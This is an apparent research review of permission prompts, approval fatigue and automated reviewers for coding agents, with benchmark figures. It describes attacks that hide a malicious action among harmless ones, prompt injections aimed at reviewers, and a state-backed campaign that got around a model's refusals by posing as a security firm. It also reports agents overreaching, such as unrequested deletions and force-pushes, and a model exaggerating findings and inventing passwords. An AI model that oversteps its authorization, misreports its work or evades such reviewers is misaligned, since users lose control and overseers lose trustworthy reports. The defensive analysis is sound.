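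In the model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, the malicious one is the 45th request and gets through 40% of the time. If it escalates 26%, the malicious one is about the 14th, and the reviewer catches it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

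Developers can prevent some unnecessary questions by rewording a vague instruction. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tested two small open-weight models whose instructions included the sentence "Some actions need approval." The researchers replaced it with a sentence limiting approval to actions for which the rules or the user's request required it. The agents then asked unnecessarily in 112 of 1,920 runs, down from 278. When approval was needed, they asked for it at about the same rate as before. In a second set of tasks, unauthorized actions rose from 244 to 260, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

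### Why users reject more plans than commands

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most of the 15 products it examined that ask for approval during a task do so for every command or every call to an outside service. Codex, which uses a sandbox boundary, comes closer to asking based on risk.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. That may be true, since plans appear less often and concern something users care about, but the difference could have other causes.

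A plan contains many steps. If a user objected to 3% of individual steps and rejected any plan with at least one such step, she would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39), even if she reviewed each step no more carefully.

A developer may also reject a plan for reasons of taste unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different software library. Rejection can be part of drafting too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers and agents writing plans together, so a developer who rejects a plan may just be asking for the next version. Rejecting a plan at that stage wastes little effort because the agent hasn't started the work.

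The rejection rate also varies between products. *Waypoint* (2026) cites HULA, a coding tool whose users approved 82% of its plans. It adds that approval doesn't show how carefully users read a plan, and cites research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust. Mitchell and colleagues similarly describe experienced developers who treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. To find out whether people catch more danger in plans than in permission prompts, researchers would need to show the same dangerous step to some users in a plan and to others in a prompt.

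A plan is a good place for an agent to ask about the user's goals. One question can replace several, and the user can correct a misunderstanding before it affects any files. But the agent still needs to prompt the user again if it departs from the plan or discovers that a step would do something the plan didn't mention.

### Showing what an action would do

Hossain and colleagues tested a prompt for cases like report.csv, where the file name and recipient look fine but the agent built the file from data the user had said not to share. The prompt, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. It then shows the combined effect of the agent's steps, which in this case is that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the records behind that statement.

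The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four screens, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions. The log screen and the Ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them tests only the effect of how the facts were organized.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
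| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, from the log to the Ledger, reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The Ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, though people decided about five seconds faster with it.

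Both detailed screens took at least twice as long as the short description and felt much more demanding. At 40 prompts a day, a developer would spend 22 minutes on the Ledger instead of 11 on the short description, so a detailed screen makes sense mainly when prompts are rare.

The study probably overstates how well the Ledger would work in practice, because half the requests were unsafe and participants had nothing else to do. The Ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they had the log or the Ledger. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

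The statement on the screen must also be right. In a separate test, the program that tracks the agent's steps missed 13 of 120 violations, so some dangerous requests would reach the user without a useful explanation. A convincing display can make this worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of presenting an agent's steps and found that it made users more confident, especially when they were wrong.

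The Ledger describes the effect and leaves the user to decide whether it breaks the restriction. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* supports that choice. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, participants called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only gave a descriptive flag, without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased. People may also give less weight to a description when the AI is right, so the study supports avoiding verdicts mainly where the software makes mistakes that a person could catch.

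### Making people think before they answer

A prompt can also require the user to think before continuing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. They could get advice from a simulated AI that identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In one design, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they requested it.

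When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forced-reflection designs, people followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions.

Across all the questions, however, forced reflection barely changed how often people found the right ingredient (57%, compared with 56%). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that these designs also reduced reliance on correct advice. The equivalent in a permission prompt would be users refusing more harmless actions. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others.

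Later tests give forced reflection less support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five AI plans for writing tasks, with errors planted in three of the plans. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. None of these exercises significantly reduced acceptance of the faulty work compared with no exercise. The assumptions group had the best raw results, but after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, it was less accurate than the group with no exercise.

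*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* gave people only part of an explanation so they had to work out the rest. This reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with no explanation, but a full explanation reduced it more. *AI Watchdog* (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics. A simple, well-timed warning reduced the rate at which people followed the chatbot's steering from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, there was no detectable benefit. Each group had only 30 people, so a modest benefit remains possible.

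For permission prompts, these results favour clear information and timely warnings over compulsory questions. Forced reflection may still be worthwhile for rare decisions on which users can form their own view. For example, a user could be asked to state a budget before seeing what the agent wants to buy. Forced reflection makes less sense for a shell command, because few users could say in advance which command the agent should run.

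### Checking partway through a task

An agent can also pause to let the user check its progress. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that schedules these checks to save time. They had watched eight people supervise agents and found that users commonly checked whether the result was right, looked for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work.

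If the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes at step j, the expected time spent on checking and repairs is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [find + correct + redo + T\*(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and T\* is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task. The model works backwards from the last step to find the checks that minimize the total. It schedules more checks when the agent is unreliable or its work is slow to redo, and fewer when checking takes the user a long time.

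Suppose an agent edits an image in 12 steps of ten seconds each and makes a mistake in step 2 that spoils everything after it. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. If she checks after step 4, it has to redo only three, which takes 30 seconds. The earlier check saves 80 seconds of the agent's time and some of the time needed to find the mistake.

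In an experiment with 48 people, the scheduled checks reduced average completion time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%) compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

Six of the seven tasks each person did contained a mistake, so these checks would save less time with a more reliable agent. The experiment also used a simulated agent and measured time, not harm. A user can replace a wrong item in a shopping basket in twenty seconds, but can't unsend an email to the wrong person by redoing the task. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest considering mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

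Users may not be good at choosing when the agent should check with them. Several thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, although the agent was most likely to get a given step wrong in that task. An agent that scheduled checks based on its record of errors would ask more often there, but users might find the interruptions annoying until they saw what went wrong.

### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

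Developers can check whether people read prompts by planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did in its experiment with testers. Mitchell and colleagues call such tests canaries, and suggest that employers give people who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

Planted errors test whether people catch mistakes, which clicks and confidence don't measure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who missed a defect in an agent's code had run tests and looked at the output, but never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect. A record of their activity alone would have made them look like careful supervisors.

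A small number of planted errors can expose a serious problem, because someone who catches dangerous commands at the rate of Anthropic's testers would catch only one or two out of ten. Planted errors also make suspicious requests more common, which might keep people alert, though it could instead teach them to recognize the tests.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. People who know about the tests might also learn to pass them without supervising any better. Each test also takes up some of the attention that developers are trying to save. The tests are therefore better suited to an organization that employs people to review agents and needs to know whether the reviews work than to someone tidying her own mailbox.

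### Undo as a substitute for asking

An agent often needn't ask before taking an action the user can easily reverse. Suppose it takes two minutes to restore a wrongly archived message. If one action in 100 is wrong, the average loss is 1.2 seconds per action, far less than the 16.3 seconds people spent on a conventional prompt. If users refuse 45% of the wrong actions when prompted, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the prompts save time only when at least 30% of the actions are wrong.

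This calculation assumes that the user notices the mistake while she can still undo it. Public incident reports show that some people whose files were damaged by coding agents found out late or never. An undo button should therefore come with a short list of what changed and keep working long enough that the user will probably look. The agent also must not be able to delete the backup, just as it can't empty the holding folder in the mailbox example.

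Undo is also limited to effects that stay within the system. Moving a file back restores it, but after a sent email is deleted from the outbox, the recipient still has it. Anthropic uses a similar distinction when it grades harm. It gives a score of zero to a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, and higher scores to damage that spreads further or can't be reversed.

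There is a strong case for using undo instead of prompts for frequent, low-risk actions, because undo still protects users who would have clicked "allow" without reading. But researchers have not yet shown in a direct comparison that undo prevents as much harm as prompts do.

### A rule for when to ask

These findings suggest that the assistant should ask when an action would have an irreversible, unusual or unrequested consequence, and that the prompt should show that consequence. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft also argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should be referred to people.

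For the agent that tidies a mailbox, the rule would work like this:

| Proposed action | Ask? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Archive an old newsletter | No | The user requested it and can move it back |
| Empty the holding folder | Yes | The user couldn't recover the messages |
| Move 3,000 messages after batches of about 50 | Yes | The number suggests a faulty search |
| Reply to a customer | Yes | The user asked only for tidying |

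A useful prompt for the second action would state that the action permanently deletes 412 messages, including nine from the accountant whose mail the user said to keep. If the prompt were only "Allow the agent to run this command?", she would have to find that out herself.

The three conditions catch different mistakes. Irreversible mistakes matter most because the user can't correct them later. An unusual action may indicate a bug or an attack, even if each step is permitted. Unrequested actions are overreach, which Yan's participants often approved when prompted. A prompt could add "you didn't ask for travel insurance", but researchers would need to test whether that changes people's decisions.

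The software must judge the combined effect of an agent's actions as well as each one separately, or it will miss cases like report.csv. The agent's own doubts aren't enough to trigger the prompt, because an agent that has confidently misunderstood the task won't have any. Something else has to compare the result with the user's instructions. (Whether a second model can do this reliably is a question for the discussion of automated reviewers.)

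## Can an automated reviewer replace human approval?

An automated reviewer can replace most routine approvals, because it stops clearly dangerous commands far more often than people clicking through prompts. It does much worse when the user's request doesn't specify what the agent may act on. In one independent test of such requests, the reviewers in three products approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization.

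### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode sorts each proposed action into one of three tiers. Anthropic described them in March 2026:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control (software that records each change to the code).
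3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, since they would let the riskiest commands skip the reviewer.

The reviewer is a second Claude model that works in two stages. In the first, fast stage, it outputs only yes or no on whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the output is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model gets the same material again and reasons step by step before making the final decision. Reasoning takes time and computing power, so the software uses it only for the few actions flagged in the first stage.

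The reviewer gets the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. The software removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and tool results, which might contain a prompt injection. But this means the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If the user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 4172, the reviewer can't see the job list where the agent found that number.

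Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer more or less information. The reviewer caught less overreach when it also got the agent's explanations and tool results. When it got only the agent's actions, it caught more overreach but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

A separate program scans web pages, files and command output before the agent reads them. If something looks like a prompt injection, the program adds a warning to the agent's context. To succeed, an attack has to mislead the agent despite any warning, and a reviewer that is never shown the attacker's text then has to approve the resulting action.

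When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and instructions to find a safer way without working around the decision. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. She then has to judge a session she may not have been following, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described when operators take over from a failing machine. Anthropic says that in unattended runs, where there is nobody to prompt, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

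### "Clean up old branches", step by step

The request to "clean up old branches", an earlier example of possible overreach, would pass through auto mode like this:

1. The agent lists the branches. This changes nothing, so it needs no review.
2. The agent picks the branches whose names fit a pattern and proposes a command to delete them from the remote server, where colleagues may still need them.
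3. The command belongs to the third tier. The reviewer gets the user's sentence and the command, but not the list of branches.
4. The fast stage flags the command. In the reasoning stage, the reviewer compares it with the request, which was vague. The deletion is destructive, and the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer, so the reviewer blocks it.
5. The agent receives the reason and can ask her which branches she meant.

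If she does want to delete the remote branches, Anthropic requires her to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" permits nothing because it doesn't specify which branch the agent may overwrite on the server. Each approval covers only one action unless the user says it should last. Auto mode therefore removes routine prompts but, by design, keeps some repetition for destructive actions.

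### Missed dangers and false alarms

In March 2026, Anthropic measured the reviewer's false positives (harmless actions it blocked) and false negatives (harmful actions it allowed), using real actions by its employees' agents and synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negatives among 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
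| False negatives among 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage makes auto mode usable. With the fast stage alone, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. In exchange, the full system misses over twice as much real overreach as the fast stage alone does.

The 17% figure represents only about nine of 52 cases, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast stage on these cases, which could make the results look better than they would on new ones.

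In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. When one user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the reviewer treated this as consent to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. It also sometimes treated approval of an earlier action as permission for a similar one.

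In these mistakes, the reviewer misjudges whether the user's agreement to a goal covers a method she may never have considered. The reasoning stage may miss more than the fast stage because it gives the model more opportunity to find something that resembles permission. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that improved its decisions overall.

### Harm in flagged sessions

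Among the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Studying flagged sessions makes sense because serious harm is probably rare, and a random sample might contain almost none. But these percentages depend on both how much harm occurs and how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes.

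This could happen if the safety systems also flag sessions in which the reviewer blocked the agent from doing something dangerous. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. If auto mode sessions contain more work, each one has more chances to cause harm, and comparing harm per action would make auto mode look better.

Anthropic didn't publish the total number of sessions in each mode or the number flagged, which would resolve part of this uncertainty. Its analysis included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and users had chosen their own mode. The result is encouraging, but only random assignment could show how much harm auto mode prevents.

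### Testing by outside companies

For two weeks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public.

Apollo then tested the reviewer on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had worked on, so the results on unseen attacks are better evidence that the improvement was general.

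Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each against several models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Without an automated reviewer | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Newest Claude models in Claude Code (average) | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without the reviewer, so the test is a poor measure of how much the reviewer adds. The difference between the two products comes mostly from their models. Codex keeps the sandbox in the setting with a reviewer and removes it in the setting without one, so the sandbox may account for some of the improvement.

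The lack of any successful attack is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 720 attempts covered only 72 different scenarios. If 4% of similar scenarios could defeat the system, a set of 72 would still contain none of them about one time in 20. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the newer ones, which a determined attacker would do. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer after the test.

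### Sandboxes and OpenAI's Auto-review

A sandbox limits the damage from a bad decision even if neither a person nor a model notices it. For example, an agent with no network access can't publish a password, however convincing its reasons. But an agent allowed to edit everything in a project folder can still ruin the project without leaving the sandbox. Useful work also often requires access to something outside the sandbox, such as the network, which weakens the isolation.

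OpenAI combines a sandbox with an automated reviewer in Codex. As OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains, the reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise stop for a person's approval, usually because they cross the sandbox's boundary. In an internal example that Trębacz and colleagues describe as illustrative, Codex took 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
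- 713 went to the reviewer, which approved them.
- 7 went to the reviewer, which refused them. Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. In synthetic tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of overreach and 0.7% of prompt injections aimed at stealing secrets, uploading data or running malicious code. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real cases.

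Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's. It gets tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can run its own read-only checks. It can therefore find out who owns job 4172, but it can also be exposed to text written by an attacker. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that it offers little protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox.

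Both companies use these controls together. Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default, so the agent must list the sites a command needs, and the reviewer approves the list for that command alone. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI staff must use the sandbox, and network rules block some destinations and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

### When the request leaves the limits unstated

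Independent researchers have found much higher error rates when requests have a clear goal but unclear limits. In April 2026, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 software operations tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. The tasks closely resemble Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block.

The reviewer allowed 70.3% of the excessive actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the reviewer because they were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. When these edits are included, the system missed 81.0% of the excessive actions. The second tier is based on the assumption that project edits are safe to review later, but in these tasks an agent could sometimes achieve the same effect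 as a risky command by editing a file.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with a third coding agent, Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of the authorized ones. The corresponding figures were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code. Codex's and Qwen Code's reviewers blocked authorized actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones, and there was no statistically reliable evidence that any of the three reviewers could tell the two kinds of action apart.

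The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but her request didn't say so. The reviewer had no access to this rule, although it could have blocked the deletion because of the uncertainty.

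A real user would know which files she meant. A permission prompt has an advantage over any outside reviewer, human or automated, because it asks the person who knows the answer. But it only works if she reads it and it shows whose files the agent is about to delete.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits. For example, one sentence allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to one part of the software. They resubmitted the same actions to the reviewers with and without the added sentence.

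| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Authorized actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in the original runs. When the researchers resubmitted the same actions, it approved 16, so its decisions also vary between attempts.

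Stating the limits helped the agents even more. When they repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three proposed an out-of-scope action. Claude Code reached the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. But these sentences came from the benchmark's answers, so they were always complete. Real users will forget some limits, and an agent that asked about every uncertainty might bring back much of the friction that auto mode removes.

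Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not make up for a lack of clear instructions. With the stronger model, Codex's reviewer missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to complete its reviews, and Claude Code blocks an action when the reviewer gives no answer. In a separate set of tasks, switching to the stronger model increased the number of legitimate actions Claude Code blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

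Codex also sometimes approved actions that its reviewer had rated as poorly authorized. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of the 30 such actions that it rated medium risk, nearly always noting that the effect was small or reversible. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer is meant to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, so some of its misses reflect a different standard for what to block, though a colleague who lost files might disagree with that standard.

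Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of hiding tool results from the reviewer, as Claude Code does. They had several models review the same actions with different information. With the limits stated but no tool results, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% when tool results were added. Hiding tool results helps protect the reviewer from prompt injection, but it can prevent the reviewer from applying a rule such as "only my jobs".

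### Two comparisons with people

Anthropic's and Yan's results seem to conflict on whether people or models make better reviewers. Anthropic's human testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while its model reviewer blocked 89.0%. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% in the group with model review.

But Yan's model only chose which actions to show people and never blocked any itself, so the difference of about six percentage points is between two groups of people and could be due to chance. If the software had blocked every action that Yan's model escalated, it would have stopped all seven cases of overreach. It would also have blocked three of the 11 necessary actions, so users would have completed 73% of the work, compared with 94% when people decided on every action.

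The two studies agree on who spots bad actions better, although seven actions are a very small test of a model. It remains unclear why Yan's participants blocked so much more than Anthropic's testers.

| | Yan, every action approved by a person | Anthropic's testers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 US residents outside the software industry | 1,053 paid testers in a coding study |
| Task | Email, travel and personal data | Coding |
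| Prompts | 18 | More than 50 in some sessions |
| Bad actions | 7 | 1 |
| Meaning of "bad" | Outside the user's request | Clearly dangerous |
| Bad actions blocked by people | 59.6% | 13.6% |

An important reason is probably that more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, which regularly reminded people that the assistant could go wrong. They had also just answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, while a coding agent's prompt usually shows a technical command.

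The number of prompts explains less, because Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The difference in what counted as a bad action should have helped Anthropic's testers, since a clearly dangerous command ought to be easier to refuse than an unrequested phone call to an airport. Neither study varied these factors separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

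### Similar models and shared mistakes

An automated reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks. Suppose an agent oversteps in 1% of its actions and the reviewer normally misses 11% of bad actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one action in 900 oversteps and is approved. But if the agent overstepped because it misread the request, a reviewer that uses a similar model may misread it in the same way. If the reviewer misses 80% of the agent's oversteps for this reason, the figure rises to one in 125.

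An automated reviewer may make the same mistaken assumptions as the agent, because companies tend to use their own models for both jobs. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and reviewer, while Claude Code and Codex each used two different models from the same company. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer prevents the agent from persuading it, but doesn't prevent both from making the same assumption.

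When Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions based on the original requests, the models missed between 29% and 87% of the out-of-scope actions. A reviewer from another company might therefore catch some of the errors that a similar model misses, but the researchers did not test whether models from one company tend to miss the same actions. Even the best setting missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the authorized ones.

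### What users lose, and when they should still review

People who stop answering approval prompts may understand less of what the agent did. This loss is probably small, since research on automation suggests that routine clicking teaches people little. But according to Anthropic, auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. Those questions can reveal limits the user forgot to state, which is the information the reviewers lacked in AmPermBench.

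Reading the agent's report afterwards may not make up for this, because someone who has absorbed the agent's reasoning is poorly placed to check it. In the experiment where an agent favoured randomly chosen options, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their own choices, sometimes almost word for word. The study did not compare permission modes.

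Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises reviewing high-stakes changes by hand. People missed most dangerous commands in one study, but a developer with time to examine one database change is in a different position from a tester answering a fiftieth prompt.

A user can set a rule that requires her approval for certain commands even in auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, such rules apply before the automated reviewer runs, so her decision apparently replaces the reviewer's check. An inattentive user could therefore make herself less safe by adding the rule. For high-stakes changes, it would be better to require approval from both the user and the reviewer.

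Limits on access don't depend on a human or an automated reviewer making a good decision. Willison wants a practical way to run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause harm. For a change to a production database, for example, the agent could work on a copy that contains no real customer records, and a developer could apply the tested change herself.

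## Does friction hinder people who want to misuse an assistant?

Permission prompts don't stop misuse, because a hostile user approves them. Identity checks, restricted access and account bans can stop people with little skill or patience, but a well-organized group can often get around them or do harm before they take effect. Attackers can also split a harmful project into requests that look harmless. A company can spot this only by comparing sessions, which gives ordinary users somewhat less privacy.

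### Friction that the user controls

Protective friction helps a user who would refuse a harmful action if she noticed it, while misuse friction aims to stop a user who wants the harm. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation before deleting a customer database. If the database belongs to the user's employer, she probably wants to keep it, and the prompt gives her a chance to say so. But a user who has broken into a rival's network wants the deletion and can confirm it with one click.

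A hostile user can also turn off the prompts, write a standing rule that allows everything or run the agent without a sandbox. An automated reviewer won't help much if it mainly checks whether the user authorized an action, because a hostile user will have authorized it. Friction meant to hinder misuse therefore has to be somewhere the user can't change it, such as in the model's training, on the company's servers or in the process for opening an account.

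Some friction, such as a cap on an agent's actions, works in both cases because it doesn't depend on the user's judgement. (In prompt injection the attacker is not the user, so protective friction can still help.)

### How autonomy reduces the labour an attack needs

Breaking into a company's network used to require skilled people at nearly every step. An agent can now do much of the work between decisions, so an attacker needs fewer of those people.

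Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

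Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. The estimate is rough because it is based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. People chose the targets and then stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, according to Anthropic's public summary. At one of these points, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving one to four hours of the model's work. If people supply only 10–20% of the effort, the same team can do five to ten times as much as it could without the model.

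These decision points worked much like permission prompts, but the people giving approval were the attackers. They approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it and later decided which data to take, so their approval helped direct the attack.

The group did meet some friction. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators posed as a legitimate security firm and gave the model small tasks without revealing their wider purpose. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the operators had to check its results. Those errors were incidental friction, and they will slow attackers less as models become more accurate. The model's forgetting between sessions hardly hindered the operators, because their software tracked progress and combined the results.

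The group had plenty of resources, so the case doesn't show that amateurs could have done the same. But models have since become able to do more of the work. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a test in which models attacked a simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in.

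OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrator control of the target systems in all 12 runs. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't show what someone could do with the public version. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it, and it was smaller and simpler than most companies' networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". The institute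 also didn't measure how much a model could help a human attacker.

Testing a model without safeguards shows what a hostile user might gain by bypassing them. At $168 a run, computing costs would deter few attackers, so preventing misuse depends more on who can use the model and what it refuses to do.

### Checks, limits and bans

Companies have several ways to make misuse harder, and all of them also affect people with good intentions.

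| Friction | Whom it mainly stops | What it costs legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | People who won't risk their own name or can't get a false one | Privacy, and failed checks |
| Restricted access | People who can't show a legitimate need | Applications, and refusals of useful work |
| Rate limits | People with only one account | Delays to large jobs |
| Account bans | People who can't easily open another account | Loss of access after a mistaken ban |
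| Staged release | Everyone outside the first group, for a time | Waiting for the new model |

Anthropic asks some Claude users for a government ID and a selfie, which an outside company, Persona, collects and stores. The check can fail if the photo is blurry or the document has expired. Anthropic may have to disclose the data if it receives a valid legal demand. TechRadar reported that the policy had already made some users fear that the company would store their data and use it for other purposes.

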